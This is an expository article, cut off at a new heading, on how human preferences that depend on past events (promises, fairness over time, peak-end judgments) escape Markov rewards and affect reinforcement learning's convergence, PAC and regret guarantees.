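# Non-Markovian Human Preferences and the Learnability Guarantees of Reinforcement Learning

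## States, rewards and what a learning guarantee promises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step it takes an action, observes what happens and receives a number, the reward. Its task is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Engineers use the method for robots, games and power systems. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists the fine-tuning of large language models among the method's main uses today.

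The reward stands in for what somebody wants. People often judge an event partly by what came before it, such as whether somebody had promised it. Such a preference is non-Markovian, meaning that it can rank the same continuations from the same state differently after different histories. Most reinforcement learning theory does not cover such preferences. Many of its strongest results also require that the learner can recover from any mistake.

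### The Markov decision process

The standard model of the learner's situation is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that state s′ follows when the learner takes action a in state s. The reward r(s, a) is the number the learner receives for taking action a in state s, which theorists usually scale to between 0 and 1. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions given the state, possibly with some randomness. The history is the full sequence of states and actions up to the present step.

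A farm pump makes a small example. It is either running or jammed, and a running pump has a fast and a slow setting.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Fast | 1 | Running or jammed, with probability ½ each |
| Running | Slow | 0.7 | Running |
| Jammed | Repair | 0 | Running |

Whether it is better to run the pump fast or slowly depends on how one adds up rewards over time. The discounted return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so later rewards count for less. The value of a policy, V(π), is its expected return from the starting state. Always running slowly has the value 0.7/(1 − γ). Let v be the value of always running fast. After one fast step the pump is equally likely to be still running, which is worth γv, or jammed, which gives no reward for a step and is worth γ²v. Hence v = 1 + ½γv + ½γ²v. With γ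 = 0.9, v is about 6.9, against 7 for the slow setting, so a patient farmer runs the pump slowly. With γ = 0.5, v is 1.6, against 1.4, so an impatient farmer runs it fast. Chen and colleagues call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, a rough measure of how many steps ahead still matter. It is ten for the patient farmer and two for the impatient one.

The other common measure is the long-run average reward, ρ, defined as the limit of E[R(T)]/T as T grows, where R(T) is the total reward over the first T steps. The slow setting earns 0.7 per step. On the fast setting, the pump runs for an average of two steps for each step it spends jammed, so it earns 2/3 per step. The average has no discount, and only losses that continue forever lower it. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, treat the average-reward model as closely related to the discounted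 one but with its own difficulties.

A classical result shows that, in the discounted model with finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy achieves the highest possible value from every state. This policy chooses actions using only the current state, so a pump operator following it doesn't need a logbook of what happened earlier.

### The Markov property, for transitions and for rewards

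The logbook is dispensable only because two separate conditions hold. Transitions are Markov if the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action:

P(next state | history, action) = P(next state | current state, action).

The pump in the example satisfies this condition because the fast setting jams it half the time, whether it has run for a day or ten years. A real pump wears out, so a description with only the states "running" and "jammed" would violate it.

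Rewards are Markov if they depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. The farmer's satisfaction with today's water must then be the same after every history that ends with the same state, action and next state.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) separate the environment from the reward. They start with a controlled Markov process, which is an environment without a reward, and ask which reward functions could be added to it. They consider only Markov rewards, for three reasons. Several disciplines already treat reward as the immediate worth of a state of affairs, as when an economist prices a solar panel. Markov rewards are also standard in reinforcement learning. Finally, a reward that depends on histories is hard to learn because there are so many histories. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward that depends on state and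 action is a table of 40 numbers. A table covering every possible sequence of 20 state–action pairs could need 40²⁰ numbers, or about 10³².

Giving up both conditions leads to the non-Markovian decision process that Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026) study in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, where the next observation and the reward are each a function of the entire past. In their chatbot example, nobody can interpret a user's "yes" without the earlier conversation, which also affects the user's next remark and satisfaction. The best policy may then have to depend on the history too, so Kar and colleagues use the best history-dependent policy as their benchmark.

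Because the transition and reward functions are separate, one can be Markov while the other is not. The difficulty with human preferences lies mainly in the reward. The pump's odds of jamming may stay the same while the farmer's opinion of a day's pumping depends on whether the neighbour has already had a turn. A reward that also depends on the time step is a much milder problem. Many models with a fixed number of steps let the reward function change from one step to the next, but the function at any given step still does not depend on what happened earlier.

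### Convergence in the limit, PAC and regret

So far we have assumed that the transition probabilities are known. A learner has to discover them, and theorists judge it by what they can prove in advance about its performance.

The oldest kind of guarantee is convergence in the limit. If πₙ is the learner's policy after n rounds of experience and V* is the best achievable value, the promise is that

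V(πₙ) → V* as n → ∞.

Leike (2016) says in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that this is usually what people mean when they write that Q-learning converges. Q-learning is an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the long-run worth of each action in each state. Chen and colleagues object that such results offer little guidance on how much data a learner needs, because the proofs hold the size of the problem fixed while the number of samples goes to infinity.

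A PAC guarantee, short for "probably approximately correct", does give a number. The user picks a tolerated shortfall ε and a tolerated probability of failure δ, and the theorem supplies a sample size N, known in advance, after which the learned policy π̂ satisfies

V(π̂) ≥ V* − ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

N may grow with the number of states and actions and as ε and δ shrink, but normally no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε and log(1/δ). A stricter variant puts a known finite limit on how many times the learner ever follows a policy that is more than ε worse than the best.

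Regret is the reward lost while learning, against a stated comparison policy. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, compare the learner with a policy that has the best long-run average reward ρ*:

Regret(T) = T·ρ* − R(T).

A learner that always runs the pump fast loses 0.7 − 2/3 = 1/30 per step on average, so its regret grows linearly, reaching about 100 after 3,000 steps. A good learner has sublinear regret, meaning that Regret(T)/T goes to zero. If the regret is 10√T, for instance, the average loss per step is 0.1 after ten thousand steps and 0.01 after a million. The total still grows without limit, so the usual term, "no-regret", is misleading.

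A learner might run the pump fast until step M and slowly forever after. Suppose its manufacturer has proved that M is finite for every pump but knows nothing else about it. The learner converges in the limit, because it is perfect from step M on. It has no PAC guarantee, because for a tolerated shortfall of 0.01 per step, no sample size is large enough for every pump. On any single pump, the expected total loss stops growing at about M/30, so the average loss per step goes to zero. But nobody can state in advance a sublinear regret bound that covers all pumps. If M is a million, the average loss at the millionth step is 1/30, and reducing it to 1/3000 takes another 99 million steps. A farmer who plans to keep the pump for ten years therefore can't use the manufacturer's proof to predict how well it will perform in that time.

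The other guarantees do not imply convergence either. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) compares them for learning in episodes, which are repeated attempts of fixed length. A PAC learner may remain ε/2 short of the best in every episode, and many algorithms do, because they stop learning once their policy is good enough. A learner with low regret may make the worst possible mistake infinitely often, provided the mistakes become rare. For example, if it errs only in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it has made about √n mistakes after n episodes. Dann and colleagues note that in medicine this would allow infinitely many patients to receive the worst available treatment.

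They also proved that no algorithm can have both sublinear expected regret and, for small ε, a finite limit on its lifetime number of mistakes, even when the only decision is which of two slot machines to play. To stay within the limit, the learner must eventually stop trying the machine that looks worse. There is a small probability that this machine is actually the better one and had an unlucky start. In that case the learner loses a fixed amount on every later play, and even a small chance of this makes the expected regret linear. Their remedy, Uniform-PAC, limits the number of mistakes for every ε simultaneously, with a single failure probability δ. It implies convergence and, for suitable bounds, sublinear regret, both with high probability. This does not contradict the impossibility result, which concerns expected regret.

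### Episodes, resets and the single run

In the episodic setting that Chen and colleagues describe, the learner has K episodes of H steps each. Before each episode it chooses a policy in the light of everything it has seen. The environment then draws a new starting state from the same distribution as always, whatever the learner did the last time. This free return to the start is a reset. Regret becomes the sum of the shortfalls of the policies that the learner used:

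Regret(K) = (V* − V(π₁)) + (V* − V(π₂)) + … + (V* − V(π_K)).

With resets, a bound on expected regret turns into a PAC guarantee by a short argument. Pick one of the K policies at random. Its expected shortfall is the expected regret divided by K. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. So the shortfall is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than the average regret divided by δ, and for sublinear regret this can be as small as one likes if K is large. (The PAC guarantee here covers one policy, chosen at the end. The impossibility result of Dann and colleagues is about the lifetime count of mistakes, so there is no conflict.)

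With a regret bound of order √(SAH³K), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, learning takes on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes. For 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and a tolerated shortfall of 1 out of a maximum return of 20, that is 320,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Halving ε quadruples the number of episodes.

The argument depends on the resets. Every episode begins from the same distribution of states, so a policy has the same expected return in the seven-thousandth episode as in the seventh. With a simulator, the learner can also try any action in any state any number of times, and no mistake affects the next trial.

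Algorithms for Markov decision processes typically rely on visiting every state many times, sometimes infinitely often, and nobody can count on that outside a game or a simulator. Leike points to Atari video games, a standard test for learning algorithms. A player who loses can restart the same game, and so has little reason to explore carefully. A robot that drives off a cliff may not get a second attempt.

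Jaksch and colleagues study learning in a single uninterrupted run, where every action counts and the learner must continue from whatever state it has reached. They assume that for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second (a communicating process), so the learner can recover from mistakes, although this takes time. The choice of comparison also matters a great deal in a single run. Their regret compares the learner with the optimal policy following its own path, whereas an earlier definition by Strehl and Littman compares the two from the states the learner visits.

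The pump shows how much these can differ. Suppose a jammed pump cannot be repaired. The slow setting still earns 0.7 per step forever. A learner that does not know the odds tries the fast setting once, and with probability ½ the pump jams and the learner never earns anything again. After a jam, the learner has no further regret if regret is measured from the jammed state, since no policy could do better from there. But compared with a pump run slowly from the start, it loses another 0.7 at every step, so its regret is linear. More data will not help, and the learner could have discovered the danger only by trying the fast setting or asking someone who knew.

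The lack of a repair action is enough to make a learner fail, even when its reward is Markov. A farmer whose preferences depend on the past causes a different problem, because the pump's current state no longer determines how much a day's water is worth to them. What happens to convergence, PAC and regret guarantees if the reward depends on the past, or if errors are permanent?

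## How human preferences depend on the past

### A test for history dependence

A farmer who cares whether the neighbour has already had a turn at the pump has a non-Markovian preference. To check for one, take two histories, h and h′, that end in the same state, and two continuations, c and d, either of which could follow. A continuation is a sequence of later actions and states. The preference is non-Markovian if, for some choice of these four,

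the person ranks c above d after h, but not after h′.

Suppose the pump is running in both cases. Continuation c gives today's water to the neighbour, and d keeps it on the farm. The farmer prefers c if the neighbour got no water the day before, and d if the neighbour got all of it. No Markov reward can produce this reversal, because under a Markov reward the past adds the same amount to the total whichever continuation follows.

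The past often affects people without causing a reversal. A farmer who lost last year's crop may be less happy with all possible futures but still rank them in the same order. Somebody who has just eaten doesn't want a second lunch, but a full stomach is part of the present state. A farmer who has seen the pump jam five times in a row will turn it down because they now expect it to jam, though their wishes haven't changed. The test therefore compares courses of events, or lotteries over them with known odds, rather than actions whose results the person has to guess.

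The result also depends on what the modeller includes in the state. Including who got the water yesterday removes the farmer's reversal but makes the state larger.

### Promises

A promise changes what other people expect, and their expectations are facts about the present. A person who keeps promises only to avoid disappointing others could therefore have a Markov preference, if the state includes those expectations. For a person who cares about having made the promise, the state would have to include the promise itself.

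Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the two motives in an experiment with 192 students in Jena. In each of eight rounds, the students chatted in pairs, sending two short messages each. They knew that a random draw would then make one of them the "dictator" and the other the recipient. The dictator alone chose between "Roll" and "Don't Roll". "Don't Roll" gave the dictator 14 euros and the recipient nothing. "Roll" gave the dictator 10 euros and the recipient a 5/6 chance of 12 euros. Most students promised in the chat to roll.

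After the chat, Vanberg switched the partners in half of the pairs. Dictators learned of the switch and could read their new recipient's earlier chat, which they did in 96% of cases. Recipients did not learn whether a switch had taken place. A recipient with a promise therefore had the same reason for hope with or without a switch, and the dictator knew this. Vanberg also paid dictators for correctly guessing how confident the recipient was that they would roll, and put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The dictators who had promised to roll behaved as follows:

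| Recipient | Share of dictators choosing Roll | Recipient's confidence, as guessed by the dictator |
|---|---|---|
| The original partner | 73% (227 of 309) | 0.80 |
| A new partner with a promise from someone else | 54% (129 of 238) | 0.76 |
| A new partner without a promise | 52% (29 of 56) | 0.62 |

Dictators kept their own promises much more often than they honoured someone else's. The difference in guessed confidence, 0.80 against 0.76, is not statistically significant, though Vanberg had only six sessions to compare, and a test on so few observations can easily miss a small difference. The difference is also too small to explain the gap in behaviour. Between the second and third rows, guessed confidence falls by 0.14, more than three times as much, but the share choosing Roll falls by only two percentage points.

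The first two rows come close to the exact test because the money at stake is the same and the expectations are nearly the same, but the dictator's own past differs. No dictator faced both situations at once, but chance decided who kept their partner. The gap of 19 points therefore suggests that in at least about a fifth of cases the choice depended on who had made the promise. Having chatted with the recipient does not seem to explain the gap. Dictators who had promised nothing rolled for 52% of their original partners and for 54% of new partners who had a promise from someone else, although this group was small.

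Expectations may also matter. In Vanberg's regressions, dictators who thought the recipient was more confident that they would roll did so more often, even after he controlled for promises. They may have felt guilty about disappointing people, or those who meant to roll may have assumed that others could tell. The recipients also hadn't given up anything because of the promise, and a promise may matter more once somebody has lent money or turned down another offer because of it.

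### Fairness over time

In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi argued that a society's welfare is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Suppose a mother has one indivisible treat, worth 1 to her daughter and 1 to her son. With equal weights, the sum is 1 whichever child gets it. If she tosses a coin, the expected sum is still ½ · 1 + ½ · 1 = 1. In 1967 Peter Diamond objected that the toss is better, because it gives both children a chance. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, defend this preference by arguing that a chance can be valuable in itself. If a 50% chance of the treat is worth 0.6 to each child, rather than 0.5, the toss is worth 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.

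Diamond's case concerns a single decision, and Machina (1989) added a second in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. The mother tosses the coin and the daughter wins. The son points out that his mother preferred a toss to giving his sister the treat outright, and asks her to toss again. She refuses because he has had his chance.

She still has the treat and both children are still waiting, just as they were before the toss. But she now prefers giving the treat to the daughter over tossing, whereas before the toss she preferred tossing. If her preferences depended only on the present situation, she would toss again after every toss, and neither child would ever get the treat.

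Bradley and Stefánsson mention two reasons for the mother to refuse a second toss. The first is that if she tosses again whenever the daughter wins the first toss, the son's overall chance rises to ½ + ½ · ½ = ¾ and the daughter's falls to ¼, so the procedure is no longer fair. The second is that the treat belonged to the daughter from the moment the coin landed. Both reasons depend on something that has already happened.

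Some decision theorists regard preferences like the mother's as irrational. Their argument relies on consequentialism, which here means that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. A mother who followed it would plan to give the treat to the winner, then want to toss again, and so fail to carry out her plan. Machina replied, in a passage quoted in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990), that such arguments assume consequentialism without stating it, and that it is close to the principle that people with these preferences reject. The mother in the story remembers the toss and carries out her plan. Consequentialism in this sense is nearly the same as the assumption that preferences are Markov, so it cannot serve as an independent argument for Markov rewards.

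Fairness can also depend on a long series of decisions. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of dividing 80,000 doses of vaccine between two countries, A and B. Under one plan, A gets 20,000 doses a month in January and February, and B gets 20,000 a month in March and April. Under a more even plan, each country gets 10,000 doses a month from January to April. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses, but the first leaves B without vaccine until March.

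Alamdari and colleagues score a history in two steps. A status function gives each party a number for how well it has done so far, such as the doses it has received. An aggregation function then turns these numbers into a judgment of fairness. They define four notions of fairness, which differ in when the judgment takes place. If the gap between the two countries' totals serves as a measure of unfairness, the plans compare like this:

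| Notion | When to compare the totals | Gap, A first | Gap, even plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term | At the end | 0 | 0 |
| Periodic | At fixed intervals, here every two months | 40,000, then 0 | 0 |
| Anytime | At every step, here every month | 20,000, 40,000, 20,000, then 0 | 0 |
| Bounded | When some condition holds, here after every 60,000 doses | 20,000 | 0 |

Even long-term fairness depends on history. Suppose 40,000 vaccine doses are left at the start of March, and one of two places, A or B, received all of the first 40,000. A fair-minded planner would send the rest to the other place. A state that describes only the stock and the means of transport therefore does not determine where the next delivery should go. COVAX, the international programme for distributing COVID vaccines, aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm used past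 allocations as an input.

A single number for fairness, such as a gap of 20,000 doses, may not record enough about the past because it does not show which country has received more. Alamdari and colleagues point out that people might want unfairness to a party at one time to be balanced by unfairness in its favour at another.

Taking turns is a stricter demand than equal totals. If a machine serves either Ann or Ben at each step and nothing else changes, there is only one state. Suppose people want the machine to alternate between the two and don't mind who goes first. The order Ann, Ann, Ben, Ben gives both the same total but breaks this rule twice. People prefer Ben after Ann and Ann after Ben, so their ranking of the two choices reverses while the state stays the same, and no Markov reward captures it.

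### Lasting losses and lasting wrongs

People call an act irreversible for two different reasons. Sometimes nobody can restore the earlier state, as with a pump that is beyond repair. In other cases the earlier state is fully restored, but people still do not consider the matter settled.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied losses that no one can undo. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model. A planner can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods, and development is permanent. The planner does not know the second period's benefits until that period begins.

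For example, suppose development is worth 1 in the first period and 6 in the second. Preservation is worth nothing in the first period and either 10 or 0 in the second, with probability ½ each. Developing at once is worth 1 + 6 = 7. A planner who waits can preserve the land if that turns out to be worth 10 and develop it otherwise, so waiting is worth ½ · 10 + ½ · 6 = 8. A planner who replaces the uncertain value of preservation with its average, 5, sees that this is less than 6, concludes that waiting is worth only 6, and wrongly develops at once.

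The difference between 8 and 6 is the quasi-option value. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines it as the value of the information that comes from delaying an irreversible commitment. If P and D are the second-period benefits of preserved and developed land, it is

E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]).

This is never negative, and the planner need not be averse to risk for it to arise.

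The planner's preferences are Markov because the benefit in each period depends only on the land's condition at that time, not on how it got that way. The planner has a reason to wait only because of the transitions. If developed land could be restored for free, developing immediately would be worth 1 + 8 = 9, and there would be no reason to wait.

A broken promise can matter to people even when the transitions involved are harmless. For example, a robot might be able to move freely between two rooms but have promised not to enter the second. If there is useful work to do in the second room, people would want the robot to go in had it made no promise. Because it promised, they want it to stay in the first room. If it enters the second room and comes back, possibly without changing anything in either room, it has still broken its promise. People may now want an apology, or less freedom for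 the robot, which they would not have wanted if it had stayed out.

People forgive some wrongs, so how long a wrong counts against someone depends on who is judging. Vanberg's students never met the same partner twice, so he could not measure how long they would have held a broken promise against a partner.

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only forward. Somebody who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. The lost afternoon itself can affect how that person ranks their options in every later choice if their preferences depend on history, but not if their preferences are Markov.

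Sunstein draws a different distinction, between the value of keeping options open, which he thinks fits climate change best, and the loss of something qualitatively distinctive, such as a species. Extinction is physically permanent, and money does not replace what is gone. In the robot's case, everything physical is back in place, and the objection is only to what happened in between.

### Whole episodes and the sum of their moments

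If a reward measured how somebody feels at each moment, the return for an episode would be the sum of those measurements, and adding a moment of pain could only make the episode worse. Psychologists call this rule temporal monotonicity. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) write that it has the force of a logical principle, but they found that people's overall judgments do not follow it.

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) tested whether people would choose the more painful of two episodes. In one trial, 32 male students held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In another, they held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. The order of the trials varied. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the two to repeat.

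Twenty-two of the 32 students chose the long trial. If they had all wanted as little pain as possible, nobody would have chosen it. The students also rated their discomfort from 0 to 14 during the trials. After a minute, their average rating was 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one, where it then fell by 2.7 points. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by two points or more, 17 preferred the long trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly. In a second experiment without the ratings during the trials, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

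Kahneman and colleagues explain the choice by a pattern from earlier studies, where the average of the worst and last moments predicted overall judgments well. Duration mattered little in those studies. For example, among patients whose colonoscopies lasted 4 to 69 minutes, it had no significant effect on how bad they judged the procedure to have been. In the cold-water trials, if the reading after a minute was also the worst, the average of the worst and last readings is 8.4 for the short trial and 7.0 for the long one.

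The students chose between whole episodes, so their choices do not directly test whether their preferences depend on history. But anyone who always judged an episode by the average of its worst and last moments would have a non-Markovian preference. Suppose their pain is now at 4. It could rise briefly to 9 and end at 3, or rise to 5 and stay there until the end. If their pain has already reached 10, the averages are (10 + 3)/2 = 6.5 and (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5, so they prefer the brief spike. If it has never been above 4, the averages are (9 + 3)/2 = 6 and (5 + 5)/2 = 5, so they prefer the steady 5.

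Kahneman and colleagues call the students' choice a mistake. The long trial contained all the pain of the short one and more, yet students tended to say that it had caused less discomfort overall and had been less cold at its worst. A person could value an experience for improving towards the end, but no student mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. Kahneman and colleagues also doubt that the students would have kept their hand in the water if offered a dry towel after the first minute, though the experiment did not test this.

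A doctor who prolongs a procedure with milder pain causes more pain, but the patient judges the whole episode less bad. Few patients would agree in advance to extra pain whose only benefit is a better memory, yet patients who had experienced both versions would probably choose to repeat the longer one. It is therefore unclear whose judgment should count in medicine. The philosopher John Broome discusses the doctor's side of this problem in *More pain or less?* (1996).

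A preference can depend on the past without being a mistake. Vanberg's dictators knew the stakes, and nearly all of those with a new partner had read that partner's chat when they chose. Machina's mother knows what a second toss would do to the children's chances. The cold-water students, by contrast, relied on a memory that was partly wrong. Six thought the long trial had been shorter, and nine noticed no difference in length. One way to tell whether a preference reflects a value or an error is to show people an accurate record of both episodes and ask them to choose again. Kahneman and colleagues asked students to choose first and compare the trials afterwards, and one student, on comparing the durations, muttered that his choice didn't seem to make much sense.

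## What a reward for the present alone cannot express

Take again the machine that serves either Ann or Ben at each step and should alternate between them. A short proof shows why no Markov reward captures this wish. With only one state, the reward consists of two numbers, r(Ann) and r(Ben). Let γ be the discount factor, greater than 0 and at most 1. People prefer the order Ann, Ben to the order Ann, Ann, so the reward must satisfy

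r(Ann) + γ·r(Ben) > r(Ann) + γ·r(Ann), and therefore r(Ben) > r(Ann).

They also prefer Ben, Ann to Ben, Ben, so it must satisfy

r(Ben) + γ·r(Ann) > r(Ben) + γ·r(Ben), and therefore r(Ann) > r(Ben).

These cannot both hold. A different discount factor would not help, because γ cancels. A reward that depends on the step number also fails, because the second step's reward for Ben would have to be both larger and smaller than its reward for Ann. Such a reward could make the machine serve Ann on odd steps and Ben on even ones, but if somebody served Ben first by mistake, the machine would serve him again on the second step.

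### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a number the learner receives. If that number can depend only on the present, turn-taking is a counterexample.

Abel and colleagues looked for such counterexamples systematically. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Alice's task can take three forms:

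- a set of acceptable policies, all of which should be optimal while every other policy is worse;
- an ordering of policies from better to worse, possibly with gaps;
- an ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length.

The policies here are deterministic and depend only on the current state. For each form, Abel and colleagues proved that there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward expresses. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the result for acceptable policies as if it held in every finite environment. It does not hold when each state allows only one action, because there is then only one policy and any reward makes it optimal.

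Their main example has two states and two actions. To put it in terms of Ann and Ben, let the state be morning or evening, and let the machine serve one person each time. A Markov reward can now treat mornings and evenings differently. Let a and b be the rewards for serving Ann and Ben in the morning, and a′ and b′ the discounted rewards for serving them in the evening. The machine has four policies:

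| Morning | Evening | Reward per day |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ann | a + a′ |
| Ann | Ben | a + b′ |
| Ben | Ann | b + a′ |
| Ben | Ben | b + b′ |

Suppose Ann needs the machine at least once a day, so only the last policy is unacceptable. If the first two policies are equally good, then a′ = b′. If the first and third are equally good, then a = b. But then the last policy earns as much as the others, so making the three good policies optimal makes the bad one optimal too.

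Alice can avoid this by letting the good policies differ in value, as long as they all earn more than the bad one. With a = a′ = 1 and b = b′ = 0, the four policies earn 2, 1, 1 and 0. This does not help if Ann and Ben should each get one turn a day, so that only the two middle policies are acceptable. The rewards of the middle two add up to a + b + a′ + b′, and so do those of the other two, so the middle two can't both earn more than both of the others.

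Some inexpressible tasks have nothing to do with the past. Alice might accept just one of two policies that differ only in a state Bob never reaches. Bob behaves identically under both, so no reward can make one score higher than the other.

Abel and colleagues also found a fast test for whether a suitable reward exists. The value of a policy is a weighted sum of the rewards,

V(π) = Σ ρ(s, a)·r(s, a),

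where ρ(s, a) is the average discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. These weights do not depend on the rewards, so Alice's requirements become linear equations and inequalities in the unknown rewards. A linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, can solve them. For a set of acceptable policies, the program makes all of them equally good. It then looks for the largest margin by which they can beat their neighbours, meaning the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. If the largest margin is zero, no Markov reward expresses the task.

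Comparing neighbours is enough because any policy that is not optimal can be turned into an optimal one through a series of improvements, each of which changes the action in one state. A series that starts at an unacceptable policy has to pass through a neighbour before it reaches the acceptable set, so the starting policy is no better than that neighbour. With 10 states and 4 actions there are about a million policies, but each has only 30 others that differ from it in one state.

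The test runs in polynomial time if the rewards can be any real numbers. If they are limited to a finite set of values, such as 0 and 1, Abel and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard for orderings of policies, so there is probably no fast method. Alice also has to know the environment, because some tasks can be expressed in each of several environments but not by a single reward that works in all of them.

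Abel and colleagues applied the test to small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly all settings, no Markov reward could express some of the sets, and the expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the sets were random, these shares do not indicate how often a Markov reward fails to express what people actually want.

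In another experiment, a Q-learning agent moved around a small grid with a goal and a fire, and 35% of its moves slipped sideways. Only two policies were acceptable, both very cautious near the fire. With a reward designed by the linear program, the agent soon found one of them. With the usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on policies close to the acceptable ones, but they did not always match.

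### The axioms behind a Markov reward

Instead of collecting counterexamples, one can ask what must be true of somebody's preferences for a Markov reward to represent them. The usual starting point is a set of four axioms by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They concern lotteries, in this case lotteries whose prizes are whole histories:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries, though they may be indifferent.
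- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, this remains so when both are mixed with the same chance of C, and the reverse also holds.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A person satisfies these axioms exactly when some function u gives each history a number such that they always prefer the lottery with the higher expected u. As Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out, this already yields a reward. If step t follows history h, the reward for t is the increase in u:

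r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

The drawback is that this reward may depend on all of h, and a learner with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

A preference for taking turns can satisfy all four axioms, so it is not irrational, at least by von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard. For example, people could give each history one point for every change from Ann to Ben or back, and prefer whatever has the highest expected score.

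The mother who would rather toss a coin than give the treat directly to either child breaks independence if the history records only who gets the treat, because independence makes an even chance of two equally good outcomes exactly as good as either one. If the history also records the toss, she may satisfy all four axioms, because a treat won in a fair toss is then a different outcome from a treat given without one.

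To get a Markov reward, one needs a further axiom. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, call theirs memorylessness. Take any history h that ends in a state s, and any two lotteries L and M over what happens from s onwards. The axiom requires that

h followed by L is at least as good as h followed by M exactly when L is at least as good as M.

Under this axiom, a first step t cannot change how the person ranks the lotteries that may follow it. Two functions that represent the same ranking of lotteries can differ only by a positive factor and a constant, so for each step t there are numbers r(t) and m(t) > 0 such that

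u(t followed by h) = r(t) + m(t)·u(h).

The number r(t) is a Markov reward, and m(t) multiplies everything that comes later. If m(t) is always 1, the formula gives a plain sum of rewards. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that this case requires a stronger axiom, additivity.

Turn-taking violates the memorylessness axiom. After Ann has had a turn, serving Ben is better than serving Ann, so the axiom requires that serving Ben also be better at the outset. After Ben has had a turn, serving Ann is better, so the axiom also requires the opposite. A promise can violate the axiom in the same way, as the robot's promise to stay out of the second room does.

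Bowling and colleagues use an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. In terms of u, it requires a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 for each step t such that, for all A and B,

u(t followed by A) − u(t followed by B) = γ(t)·(u(A) − u(B)).

A first step can therefore shrink the difference between two futures, but it cannot reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy this axiom and the other four exactly when some Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, represents them. If people do not mind whether Ann or Ben goes first, u(Ann) = u(Ben), so the right-hand side is zero. But after Ann has had a turn, a turn for Ben is strictly better than another for Ann, so the left-hand side is not zero.

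Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, ranks pairs of a starting state and a policy rather than histories. He assumes that the ranking does not depend on the time or the history, an assumption that fails when a promise matters in itself. With seven additional axioms, he again derives a reward and a variable discount factor, which may sometimes exceed 1 as long as the distant future counts for less and less. A constant discount factor is more restrictive. Pitis describes a walker whose preferences do not depend on history and who can follow any of three paths along a cliff, jumping down but not climbing back up. He assigns values to the possible walks that look reasonable and satisfy his axioms, yet no reward on the three paths with a constant discount factor reproduces them.

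Predicting the future and judging which future is better can require different information. People can predict what will happen if the robot enters the second room without knowing about its promise, but they need to know about the promise to judge whether the robot should enter. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend memorylessness by arguing that if the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, it should also contain everything needed to compare possible futures. When preferences are not memoryless, they suggest adding information about the past to the state. One of Pitis's reasons for his assumption is that many learning programs choose their actions from the current state alone. That is a practical reason to build such programs for suitable tasks, but it is not evidence about what people want. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*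 (2026) drops the assumption and gives a person a separate ranking of plans for each full history.

### Exactly one visit to the petrol station

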